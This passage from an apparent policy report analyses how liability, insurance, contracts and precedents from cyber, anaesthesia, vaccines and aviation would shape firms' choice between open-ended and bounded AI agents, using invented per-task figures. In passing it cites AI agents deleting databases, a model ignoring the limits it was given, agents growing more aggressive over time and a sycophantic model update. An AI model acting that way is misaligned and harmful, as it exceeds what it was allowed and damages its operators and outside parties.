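The supplier's cash-recovery agent mostly falls outside that exclusion. Although its goal has no end point, it does one kind of work with a known set of tools, and other firms' collections agents would provide comparable traces. A role limits an agent's tasks and permissions but does not determine whether the agent has a reason to continue. A general office assistant might fail the test even though its jobs are bounded.

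The theorem does give the insurer one reason to care about stopping points, because an agent that never finishes has no maximum number of steps. The insurer would have to impose one, perhaps by capping the steps in each task or by treating each month's work as a separate episode. A cap would also limit the harm, while monthly episodes would only divide up the record and might hide that the agent is becoming more aggressive over time.

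### When many clients use the same model

A large pool keeps the loading small only if clients' losses are independent. Most business agents run on models from three companies, so one faulty update could affect thousands of clients in the same week. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after a week because many users found the model sycophantic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that exclusions and low limits can contain this kind of risk for now. It also notes that most companies building agents keep a second provider ready, although a backup helps more with an outage than with a model that behaves badly while appearing to work.

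Xu and colleagues prove that adding clients can't remove a shared risk. Suppose a fault has probability *q* and raises the average claim from *μ*₀ to *μ*₁. As the pool grows, the variance of the average claim falls only as far as *q*(1 − *q*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)². If the insurer can't pay the claims when the fault occurs, its chance of ruin stays at about *q* or more, however many clients it has.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in a shared model multiplies the harm from every agent by ten. The insurer holds enough capital to cover the losses in such a year, again at a cost of 10%. The table also shows what happens if the fault makes bounded agents ignore their limits and do as much harm as open-ended ones.

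| Per task | Expected claims | Cost of capital | Premium | Supplier's gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open-ended | 43.6 | 35.6 | 79.2 | −4.2 |
| Bounded, limits hold | 2.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 41.0 |
| Bounded, limits fail | 6.0 | 39.4 | 45.4 | −0.4 |

If the limits hold, shared risk greatly strengthens the case for the bounded agent and makes the insured open-ended agent unprofitable. If the limits fail along with the model, the bounded agent costs almost as much to insure per unit of value as the open-ended one, although it does little harm in an ordinary year. An insurer worried about shared faults therefore has good reason to charge less when ordinary software blocks a fourth reminder than when a written instruction tells the agent to stop after three, because the instruction works only if the model obeys it.

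Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, advises insurers to plan separately for routine claims and for this kind of accumulated loss, as they do in cyber insurance. Insurers could also pass a fixed share of premiums and claims to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Reinsurance spreads the loss more widely, but a reinsurer that covers many insurers may find that they are all exposed to the same three models.

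### A high price or no price

Insurers seem likely to charge a lot for some open-ended agents and refuse to cover others. They will probably offer a price for an agent with a familiar job, even if its goal is endless. Zhu would base that price mainly on the agent's autonomy and permissions, such as whether it can make payments, contact outsiders or change live systems. Boddy and Joseph would charge for persistence, but their way of measuring it is untested. For now, the goal will probably affect the price only through what the agent does in tests and traces. If the supplier's two agents had the same permissions and behaved alike in a short test, their premiums would be nearly the same.

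Insurers have more reason to refuse to cover agents that explore freely or invent new goals than bounded ones. How a refusal affects the supplier's choice of agent depends on the supplier's assets and whether it needs insurance.

| Situation | Gain from open-ended agent | Gain from bounded agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Insurer charges 40 and 2 | 35 | 43 |
| Insurer charges 21 for either | 54 | 24 |
| No cover for open-ended agents; supplier can pay any loss | 35 | 43 |
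| No cover for open-ended agents; supplier has 25,000 | 65 | 43 |
| No cover for open-ended agents; insurance is compulsory | cannot run it | 43 |

Refusing to insure open-ended agents encourages suppliers to deploy bounded ones as effectively as an accurate premium would, provided the supplier can pay for any harm itself. Refusal is stricter than any premium if the law or the supplier's customers require insurance. It fails if the supplier can't pay for the harm and is free to go uninsured. Charging the same premium for both kinds of agent is the worst option for bounded agents and the easiest for an insurer to offer.

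Prices could become more accurate as claims accumulate, but only if insurers record the right facts. Zhu wants them to label AI claims by cause from the start, with categories such as hijacked instructions, mistaken decisions by the agent and failures at a supplier. These categories don't show whether the agent's goal had a stopping point, so unless claims files also include the agent's instructions, insurers could pay claims for years without learning how much more open-ended agents cost them.

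## Whether insurance makes deployers more careful

A supplier that pays for its own losses has a reason to reduce them. If it can afford any loss its open-ended agent causes, it can save 20 in expected damages per task by spending 10 to have a person approve the agent's drastic steps. Once it buys a policy that covers every loss for a fixed premium, neither the approval step nor switching to the bounded agent saves it anything. This is moral hazard, and it suggests that insurance undoes much of what liability achieves. Others think insurers will make their clients more careful than liability alone would, because the insurers now bear the losses.

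### Leaving part of the loss with the client

An insurer's simplest remedy for moral hazard is a deductible, but with these two agents a small deductible favors the open-ended one. Suppose the premium is the same for both and the deductible is 1,000. The bounded agent causes a loss once in 500 tasks, so the deductible costs the supplier 2 per task. The open-ended agent causes a loss once in 2,500 tasks, so the deductible costs 0.40 per task. The supplier would prefer the bounded agent only if the deductible exceeded 80,000, and the policy would then provide little insurance, since it would cover less than 20,000 of a 100,000 loss.

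Insurance that pays only a share of each loss works better. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that, among businesses with a cyber policy, the policy covers 28% of the losses in an average breach. A supplier that had to cover the other 72% of the harm from either agent would lose 27 more per task with the open-ended one. That is close to the 30 needed to make it switch, but the incentive stays this strong only because most of the loss is uninsured.

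### Insurers as private regulators

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. It assumes that insurers know more than their clients about what causes accidents, gain from preventing them, and can change what clients do.

There are good reasons to think insurers can make their clients more careful. An insurer sees claims from thousands of firms, while a single firm may never have had a serious accident. Once a client has paid its premium, every loss avoided saves the insurer money. The insurer can also win customers by finding a cheap precaution, requiring it and cutting the premium by more than the precaution costs. It can inspect clients, give safety advice, set conditions of cover and charge careful clients less.

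An insurer may even value a precaution that its client would not buy on its own. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of the article, gives the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps owners recover stolen cars. Lojack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, a benefit its buyer can't charge for. Insurers cover many of those other cars, so they often give owners who install it 20% off their premiums.

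The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but doubt that this happens often. One reason is that competition discourages insurers from investing in prevention. If one insurer pays engineers to make a client safer, a rival that didn't pay for that work can offer the client a lower premium the next year. Sceptics also point out that much of what insurers do only restores the incentive to be careful that insurance had weakened.

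Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers could have a shared interest in keeping risk high. Each insurer benefits in the short term when its own clients become safer, but insurers as a group would have little to sell in a world without risk. This objection seems weaker for AI agents than the one about competition, since insurers are currently trying to avoid the risk and would have to act together to increase it.

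### Trout's model

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to identify when insurance makes firms more careful and when it makes them less careful. He compares how firms behave with insurance to how the same firms would behave without it. If uninsured firms already take the right amount of care, insurers can't improve on it. Insurers can reduce harm only where something else has weakened firms' incentive to take care, and only if their efforts outweigh the moral hazard they create. Trout calls such a reduction a "net regulatory effect".

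The supplier's choices fit the model well. The table shows the expected harm per task under strict liability, assuming the premium doesn't vary with the agent's goal.

| | Uninsured | Insured, no conditions | Insured, approval step required |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supplier that can pay for any loss | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Supplier with 25,000 in assets | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Without insurance, the rich supplier keeps the open-ended agent and pays for approvals, which leaves it 2 per task better off than the bounded agent would. Insurance without conditions leads it to drop the approvals. An insurer that requires them only brings the harm back down to 20, the level without insurance, which is the sceptics' complaint. The poorer supplier never had a reason to pay for approvals, since they would save it only 5, so the same requirement halves the harm it does. But it wouldn't buy this policy by choice,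 so the improvement depends on the law or its customers requiring insurance.

Trout then looks for weakened incentives among the companies developing the most advanced AI. He finds little sign that the largest are judgment-proof in the ordinary sense, and puts more weight on other problems:

- Companies racing for market share may neglect safety.
- Safety research is expensive at the start, and rivals benefit from the results.
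- One disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, so each company may leave prevention to the others.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and nobody in the industry has experience of a major accident.

A month later, in the shorter essay *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) adds that even these companies could not pay for a large enough catastrophe. That seems right, given the sums in Anthropic's own filing.

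Insurers also have to act on these problems, and Trout lists conditions that make them more likely to do so. The right-hand column of the table below shows how these conditions apply to an ordinary deployer.

| Insurers do more to prevent losses when | Developers of the most advanced models | A deployer such as the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| policies are few and large | Yes, if the law required large policies | No |
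| the losses are rare disasters that hurt outsiders | Yes, for some risks | Occasionally |
| the insurer specialises, or its clients own it | Only if somebody founds one | A few specialist sellers exist |
| liability is clear and strict | Not yet | Rarely |
| the law and the technology change slowly | No | No |

People in the insurance industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. The kind of loss also seems to matter. In the pollution studies Trout cites, insurance against frequent, minor pollution had a weak effect on pollution or even increased it, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

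He concludes that insurance could do a lot of good in advanced AI but won't without government intervention. He would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, and would bar them from using a subsidiary as their insurer. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Either the developers would then have to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its clients), or the government would push insurers into a joint pool, as happened with nuclear power.

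Trout contrasts this with a broad requirement that many developers and deployers carry modest policies for all kinds of harm. He predicts that it would do "little if anything" to make society better off, because insurers would spread their efforts over too many small clients and wait for claims. His model is qualitative and doesn't estimate the size of any effect. (His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, didn't fund the research.) Still, he expects little from insurance for firms like the supplier, even though he supports using it as a form of regulation. Nor would anyone learn what goal the supplier had written from a policy covering catastrophic risks at the developer.

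### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance is the nearest precedent, since it also covers a fast-changing technology that outsiders find hard to inspect. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that it did little to reduce clients' risk in more than two decades. Most insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed how a client had set up its defences. They based premiums mainly on a client's revenue and industry, so a firm that spent more on security often paid no less for insurance. Many could have inspected more closely but feared losing clients to less demanding rivals.

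Insurers were also slow to learn which precautions worked. After a breach, the lawyers they provided sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because a victim's lawyers might obtain the record. Omitting this information can lower what the insurer pays without making another breach less likely. Talesh and Cunningham, whose 2021 study Trout cites, concluded that big data and new technology had changed insurers' behaviour very little, and called the effect "largely symbolic".

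This evidence concerns insurers' methods, so it is better evidence that insurers gave clients no incentive to improve their security than that insurance had no effect on it. Profits don't settle the question either, because an insurer can make money for years from clients whose security never improves. In 2017 cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims, even though the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion in insured losses that year. Trout takes this as a sign that they priced the risk well overall, but he accepts that it is weak evidence that they could tell safer clients from riskier ones.

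*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, many of whose authors work for insurers or brokers, is more optimistic. It uses regulators' data to sort the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups by loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims. The best quartile consistently had ratios more than 20% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. The paper concludes that insurers reduced the number and size of claims by selecting clients better, requiring safeguards and giving advice.

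The same gap could appear even if no firm's security improved. Suppose every insurer charges a premium of 8, but half of them cover careful firms with expected losses of 2 and the other half cover careless firms with expected losses of 6. Their loss ratios are 25% and 75%, and the gap of 50 points comes entirely from which clients they chose. If attacks then become twice as costly before premiums can rise, the gap doubles.

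Luck would also produce a gap, because the comparison sorts insurers by loss ratio, the result it is meant to explain. If 20 equally good insurers had loss ratios that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 22 points, the best five would average about 53 points lower than the worst five. A few large claims could easily cause that much variation at a smaller insurer.

The report also cites a survey of German businesses. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured firms and by about 250% in the economy as a whole. This is better evidence because it concerns losses rather than insurers' finances. But firms that buy cyber insurance may be the ones that were already improving their security. If insurers also turned away the weakest applicants during those years, the insured group would look better and the uninsured group worse, even if no firm had changed its security.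 To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same firms before and after they bought cover.

The evidence from car insurance is clearer. Trout cites a US study by Jin and Vasserman of drivers who could let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. The drivers who agreed were already safer than average, and they then became 30% safer. Selection and a change in behaviour can therefore occur in the same programme, and the cyber figures may well reflect both.

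The best case that cyber insurance makes clients more careful is multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in a second way, such as with a code sent to a phone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making it standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could have required it much earlier, and that doing so would have made the surge in ransomware less severe. It is easy to describe and works for nearly every client. Insurers can at least check that a client has it, though Schwarcz and Wolff warn that a questionnaire won't reveal whether the client set it up properly.

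### Anaesthesia and the closed claims

Insurers did much better in anaesthesia. In the 1970s, malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose sharply. In response, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, which collected confidential claims from many insurers, analysed what had gone wrong and turned the findings into recommended practice. Anaesthetists who adopted the recommendations paid 15–25% less for insurance.

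*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that about one patient in 10,000 died in the 1970s, compared with one in 100,000 two decades later. Death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32% over the same period. Premiums also fell, even though the average payment per successful claim rose. There was no comparison group, and drugs, equipment and training also change over twenty years, so the whole tenfold fall in deaths can't be attributed to the project. The paper says only that the project is widely regarded as a major cause.

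Cyber insurance lacked several features of the project. The project studied claims that were already closed, so lawyers had less reason to hide what had happened. Insurers pooled their data, so none had to pay for research that its rivals could use for free. Anaesthetists do broadly similar work, so a lesson from one hospital applied in others. Their own professional body issued the advice.

Workers' compensation has some of the same advantages. Trout reports that US injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers liable regardless of fault and insurers had sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Ben-Shahar and Logue add, in the Cato Institute version of their article, that basing each employer's premiums on its own claims has improved safety, especially at larger firms. Those firms have enough accidents for their claims to affect their premiums. By contrast, the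 supplier's open-ended agent would cause a large loss only once in five years if it ran 500 tasks a year.

A closed-claims project for agents could work for common tasks such as chasing invoices, where many firms use similar tools. It would have to be quick, because findings about one generation of models may not apply to the next. Reviewers would also need to record whether each agent had a stopping point. Otherwise the obvious lesson would be about access to data, as it was in the Replit and PocketOS cases.

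### Silent cover, exclusions and conditions

Silent cover creates moral hazard for the supplier but comes with none of the inspections, advice or discounts that Ben-Shahar and Logue describe. It corresponds to the column with no conditions in the table above, where both suppliers do the most harm.

When an insurer excludes losses caused by an AI agent, it removes the moral hazard because those losses are no longer insured. A supplier that can pay for its losses then has an incentive to be careful again, but the exclusion doesn't give it the knowledge to act on that incentive. A manager who believes that an open-ended agent is safe because it hasn't yet caused a loss will go on believing it, since no underwriter is there to point out that other firms' agents have caused losses.

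Insurance that sets prices and conditions can correct that mistake, but only for things the insurer measures. Suppose the insurer charges 40 for an agent that takes drastic steps without approval and 20 for one that needs approval, and never asks about the agent's goal. With the approval step, the supplier gains 45 from the open-ended agent. If it used the bounded agent, it would pay 20 for cover that costs the insurer 2 and gain only 25. The policy makes the supplier more careful but also discourages it from using the bounded agent.

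Policy conditions can also work against bounded agents after a loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers exclude losses caused by a defect in the underlying model. Before applying the exclusion, a claims adjuster would check, among other things, that the client's system prompt hadn't put "inappropriate pressure" on the model. Few other proposals have an insurer examine anything like the agent's goal. But if the adjuster found such pressure, the client would be at fault rather than the model, so the exclusion wouldn't apply and the insurer would pay. If a supplier had set a sensible limit and the model ignored it, the supplier could lose its cover.

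### Would insurers ask for a stopping point?

An insurer competing for the supplier's business will look for the cheapest way to make the agent acceptable. Requiring approvals costs the supplier 10 per task and leaves a premium of 20, for a total of 30. Requiring a bounded goal costs it 30 in lost value and leaves a premium of 2, for a total of 32. The insurer that requires only approvals therefore wins the customer. In these figures, approvals are also better for society, by the same 2 per task.

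The result depends on how well the approvals work. If they prevented less than 45% of the harm, the bounded goal would be cheaper. A credit controller who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them, and an insurer that checks only whether someone clicked "approve" won't notice. The insurer would have to test the reviewers, for example by slipping in a request they should refuse.

Approvals, logs and narrow permissions also appeal to insurers for practical reasons. The same requirements suit coding, collections and booking agents, and an auditor can confirm them from settings and records. A stopping point, however, has to suit the particular job. Insurers increasingly use automatic scans for small clients, and these can find an exposed password far more easily than an instruction that doesn't say when the agent should stop.

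Negligence law gives insurers another reason not to press clients to limit their agents' goals. Courts judge care partly by what is usual in the industry. Trout points out that an insurer covering most of an industry may therefore prefer not to raise its standards, because any client that fell short would become easier to sue. If a large insurer announced that careful firms always give their agents a stopping point, claimants could use that statement against any client that hadn't done so. Strict liability would remove this concern, since the insurer would have to pay whether or not the client had been careful.

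The requirement most likely to spread is a cap on messages, spending or running time, enforced by ordinary software. Like multi-factor authentication, such a cap is simple, cheap and easy to check, especially if the companies that host the models share their records of tool calls with insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that these companies could also report how clients structure their system prompts. A cap of 600 messages would stop the cash-recovery agent at the same point as the reminder agent, but an insurer worried about losing customers might set the cap at 60,000.

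## How firms respond when liability rises

So far in this report, a large enough charge has always led the supplier to choose the bounded agent, because the supplier usually had only two agents to choose between. A real firm facing higher liability can also stop selling its product, or keep selling it unchanged and pay, instead of making it safer. The best evidence of what firms do comes from medical devices, vaccines and small aircraft.

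### Safer products

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) studied how liability costs affected research and new products at US manufacturers. At the average level of liability costs in the sample, liability raised research intensity by 15%. The effect on new products was positive at low to moderate liability costs and negative at very high ones. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits firms worrying about design-defect claims. But the study compared different firms in the 1980s, so some of the causation could run the other way. Firms that invent a lot may pay more for liability insurance because their products are untried.

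In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) studied caps that some US states imposed between 1985 and 2005 on damages for losses such as pain and suffering, including in medical malpractice cases. The caps reduced patenting of medical instruments by about 14%, while similar non-medical instruments showed no effect. They argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that lower their risk, so a cap on damages shrinks the market for those devices. The fall was largest in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics.

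The doctors in that study paid for accidents, as liable deployers would, and the companies that sold to them responded. Deployers might similarly ask for agents with built-in limits. However, patents measure invention rather than injuries avoided, and most of the response to the caps took at least five years. Limiting an agent's goal requires no invention, so deployers could do it much faster.

The short-run evidence on lawsuits is less encouraging. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm faced mass litigation over a type of device, it was about 40% less likely in any year to apply for approval of a new device of that type. The litigation lasted seven years on average. Competitors selling the same type of device slowed down about half as much. Applications recovered around the second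 year after the litigation ended.

The devices that firms introduced during and after litigation seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them, and firms filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits. But nobody knew how often doctors used each device, so the injury figures are only suggestive.

Part of the delay may have been a legal tactic. A redesign can help a claimant argue that the original was defective, and lawyers advise firms to think carefully before changing a product during a lawsuit. A developer defending an open-ended collections agent in court might therefore put off adding a stopping point, even if it had decided the agent needed one. But firms don't always wait. Replit and Railway changed their products within days of the database deletions.

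### Withdrawal

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Fearing similar lawsuits, other suppliers of implant materials began to leave the market. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that patenting of implants then fell by 36% compared with other medical devices. That figure excludes jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits, and covers devices such as heart valves and replacement hips. American implant makers also lost ground to foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. DuPont's own polymer research didn't decline, because implants were a small part of its business.

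Galasso and Luo expect the same thing wherever a large supplier of a general-purpose input sells to small firms that could go bankrupt, and they name AI as a likely case. Suppose a model developer earns 3 per task from small firms that supply collections agents, and the law makes it cover the 30 per task that those firms can't pay. If the developer can't tell open-ended agents from bounded ones or raise its prices enough, it may refuse to serve debt collectors, which would remove the bounded reminder agent as well as the open-ended cash-recovery agent.

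Vaccine makers faced a similar surge in claims. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Production problems at Lederle in 1984 led to shortages. Liability may not have been the only reason for the withdrawals. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, find that high fixed costs and competition on price and quality also drive firms out of vaccine markets, usually leaving one or very few producers of each vaccine.

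Small aircraft are the most dramatic case. According to Rodriguez, in *Tort Reform & GARA*, annual US sales fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while the industry's liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1992. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, and its chief executive said lawsuits were the only reason. But he was asking Congress for protection at the time, and Congress thought liability was a significant factor but not the only one.

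Beech, another manufacturer, studied 203 crashes over four years and found that design or manufacturing defects had caused none of them, yet it spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. If its finding is right, a better aeroplane would have saved Beech very little. Leaving the market would have saved much more, at least on future planes. Liability favours a safer design only to the extent that the design lowers the manufacturer's liability costs. If each of the supplier's agents added 20 per task in legal costs regardless of how it behaved, the supplier's gain would fall from 43 to 23 for the bounded agent and from 35 to 15 for the open-ended one. The gap between them would stay at 8, but both would compare poorly with a human credit controller.

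Even without those legal costs, a rise in liability can lead a firm to replace an open-ended agent with a person rather than a bounded agent. In the earlier example, the credit controller brought the supplier 44 per task, and the supplier didn't pay for the harm a careful employee caused. As the share of agents' harm that the supplier expects to pay for rises from zero, it keeps the open-ended agent until the share reaches 77.5%. It then goes back to the credit controller and never chooses the bounded agent, which by that point yields only about 43.5.

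### Little or no change

Liability may also add little because firms already have other reasons to be careful. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that buyers avoid products known to be dangerous and that regulators already require many precautions. They expect both pressures to be strongest for products that sell in large numbers, since journalists and regulators pay more attention to a car or a popular drug than to a local manufacturer's space heater. They conclude that product liability's benefits may often be smaller than its costs.

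Philipson, Sun and Goldman apply similar reasoning to medicines. If the US drug regulator already demands more safety work than the threat of lawsuits would produce, liability raises the price without making the medicine safer.

Market pressure and regulation do little to restrain the supplier. The caterer isn't its customer, so it can't take its business elsewhere, and the supplier's own customers may never hear about the spoiled food. Regulation is also thin, at least for the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls the advance regulation of their development and release "anemic". Polinsky and Shavell themselves expect market pressure to be weaker when harm is small, infrequent or hard to trace, and much of the harm from agents will fit that description. Liability is therefore more useful in principle for business agents than for cars or drugs, but that doesn't make firms more likely to respond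 to it.

Liability can also change how people use a product whose design is already fixed. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once they were 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) compared planes on either side of the 18-year cutoff. Manufacturers can hardly redesign planes that old, so any change had to come from owners and pilots. Once the manufacturer was no longer liable, they flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013) quotes the later estimate that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%.

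A deployer whose agent might delete the deployer's own database is in the pilot's position. If it expects the developer to pay, it has less reason to keep backups, restrict access or tell the agent when to stop. The result applies less well to losses to outsiders, because a pilot who crashes usually suffers too, while the supplier loses nothing when the caterer's food spoils unless the law makes the supplier pay.

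The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* describes product liability's overall record as mixed. It warns that a law biased against new kinds of risk will discourage new products even when they are safer than the old ones. The reminder agent could face this bias because a jury may find its mistakes stranger and less forgivable than the credit controller's, even though it does a third as much harm in the example.

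### What a deployer can do besides bounding the goal

Suppose the supplier keeps using an agent but wants to reduce what it may have to pay. The table uses the same invented figures as before, all per task, and adds three responses. The first removes the agent's ability to control refrigerators and report customers to credit agencies. The other two require a person to approve every action. In one, the person reads each action properly, and in the other, they just click "approve".

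| Response | Cost or lost value | Harm that remains | Gain if the supplier pays for all harm | Gain if a court accepts this as reasonable care |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the open-ended agent as it is | 0 | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Bound the goal | 30 | 2 | 43 | 45 |
| Have a person approve drastic steps | 10 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Narrow the permissions | 5 | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Sign off every action, reading each one | 30 | 4 | 41 | 45 |
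| Sign off every action without reading | 3 | 36 | 36 | 72 |

Under strict liability, the best response is to narrow the agent's permissions. Bounding its goal would be better only if narrower permissions prevented less than about a third of the harm. Once the supplier has narrowed the permissions, bounding the goal as well would reduce the agent's value by up to another 25 and prevent at most 16 of harm. A firm whose agent does damage mainly through one dangerous tool will therefore remove the tool and leave the goal unbounded. A firm can't do this with an agent that does damage through email, because the agent needs email to do its job.

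The last row shows how human approval can shield a supplier from liability. Signing without reading prevents only a tenth of the harm, but if a court accepts the signature as reasonable care, the supplier gains 72, far more than from a bounded goal or a proper review. This danger is greatest under negligence. Under strict liability, the same signature leaves the supplier only 1 better off than doing nothing.

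The person who signs may get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. That person can shield the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. If the supplier's credit controller approves 600 messages a day and misses one threat, the supplier can discipline the credit controller and leave the goal unchanged.

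The employee's signature may protect the developer, which can argue that its customer had a person check every action and that this person approved the harmful one. California bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, but they can still point to the fault of others, so the developer could make this argument there too. The signature doesn't protect the supplier from the caterer's claim in the same way, because the supplier is liable for its employee's mistake.

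### Contracts that move the loss

A firm can also leave the agent unchanged and use contracts to make someone else pay for the losses. CSIS describes caps on vendors' liability as pushing the remaining risk down to the businesses that deploy AI, and from them to consumers. Limited insurance gives developers a strong reason to insist on these caps. According to CSIS, OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of coverage.

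Suppose the supplier pays the caterer 100,000 and then discovers that the model ignored a clear instruction. If the supplier's contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees of 6,000, the supplier recovers 6,000 and bears the other 94,000. The cap leaves most of the loss with the firm that wrote the goal, which is where it should fall if liability is to encourage firms to choose bounded agents. But the cap also weakens the developer's incentive to build a model that respects limits, and a bounded goal is worth much less if the model may ignore it.

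The supplier can in turn pass losses on to its customers. It might add a clause to its refrigerator leases denying responsibility for mistakes by automated systems. Suppose half of the harm from each agent falls on customers who have signed such a clause, and the courts enforce it. The supplier then expects to pay 20 for the open-ended agent and 1 for the bounded one. Its gains after those payments are 55 and 44, so it goes back to the open-ended agent. Shifting just over a fifth of the harm would be enough to reverse its choice.

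Customers who understood the clause would ask for a lower price, which would restore some of the incentive. But they would have to know what goal the supplier had given its agent, and few will. The clause doesn't bind the caterer, who never signed a lease. Courts also refuse to enforce some disclaimers, particularly for personal injury, and under the new European rules a manufacturer can't exclude its product liability to victims.

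An indemnity can shift losses from the supplier to the developer, who promises to pay claims made against the supplier. If it covered everything the agent did, it would remove the supplier's reason to limit the agent's goal, just as full insurance at a flat premium would. The developer could avoid this by making the indemnity depend on a spending cap or a stopping rule. Because the developer writes the contract and often hosts the model, it could check such a condition more easily than most insurers could.

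### Asking for limits on liability

If the supplier goes from paying for none of the harm to paying for all of it, and switches to the bounded agent, its gain per task falls by 32, from 75 to 43. Society gains only 8 per task, because harm falls by 38 but value also falls by 30. A firm running 10,000 tasks a year would find it worth spending up to 320,000 a year to prevent a change in the law that would benefit society as a whole by 80,000. The people who would gain most from the change are future victims, who don't yet know who they are.

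Industries have won such limits before, and the form of the limit matters for who still has a reason to be careful.

- The 1986 vaccine law set up a no-fault compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose. In return it protected manufacturers from several kinds of claim, and in *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court held that this included every claim that a vaccine's design had caused a harmful side effect.
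- The 1994 aircraft law left manufacturers liable for the first 18 years.
- The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 protected companies that supplied materials for implants, provided they took no part in designing or making the implant itself.

Supporters of limits can point out that Cessna started making small planes again soon after the aircraft law passed, and that patenting of implants recovered gradually, beginning four or five years after the 1998 Act. Galasso and Luo offer the recovery in patenting only as an illustration, not as an estimate of the law's effect. They put the cost of the implants lost to withdrawal at $4.1 billion a year or more, not counting any injuries that the missing devices might have caused.

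The argument against limits on liability is that they also protect firms that could have been more careful. A law for AI modelled on the vaccine Act would stop the caterer from arguing that a bounded agent was a safer alternative design. A compensation fund could still pay for the food, but if it were financed by a flat tax on each task, the supplier would pay the same whether or not it used a bounded agent. An 18-year limit would have almost no effect on software that developers replace every few months.

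The implant law is the best model for preserving the choice between goals. An AI version would protect a developer that only supplied a general-purpose model, while leaving the firm that built the agent or set its goal fully liable. This would make developers less likely to abandon whole lines of work. But victims would have nobody else to sue when a small deployer couldn't pay, so the law would also need to make insurance compulsory.

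Some proposals in Congress would reduce AI developers' liability, and others would increase liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, if the developers publish technical information about their models. The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to sue. Axios reported in August 2026 that a Senate bill would require online platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that increase children's engagement, and that the House had passed a bill, the KIDS Act, without that duty. Getting as much engagement as possible is an open-ended goal, so the Senate bill comes unusually close to holding firms responsible for pursuing such a goal, though only where children are concerned.

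### Reasons not to investigate

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, but he thinks the prospect of being sued discourages them from investigating the risks of their models and from disclosing what they find. Because society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks, he calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse".

The supplier's figures show how this could work for a deployer. Suppose a free test would reveal whether the open-ended agent takes drastic steps. If the supplier never runs the test, a court would find it careless in 30% of cases, and its expected charge is 12. If it runs the test, sees the danger and carries on, a court would find it careless in 90% of cases, and the expected charge rises to 36. The open-ended agent is worth 63 to the supplier untested but only 39 once the test has revealed the danger, so the supplier would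 then switch to the bounded agent, which is worth 45. The test is free and leads to a better decision, but running it leaves the supplier 18 worse off per task.

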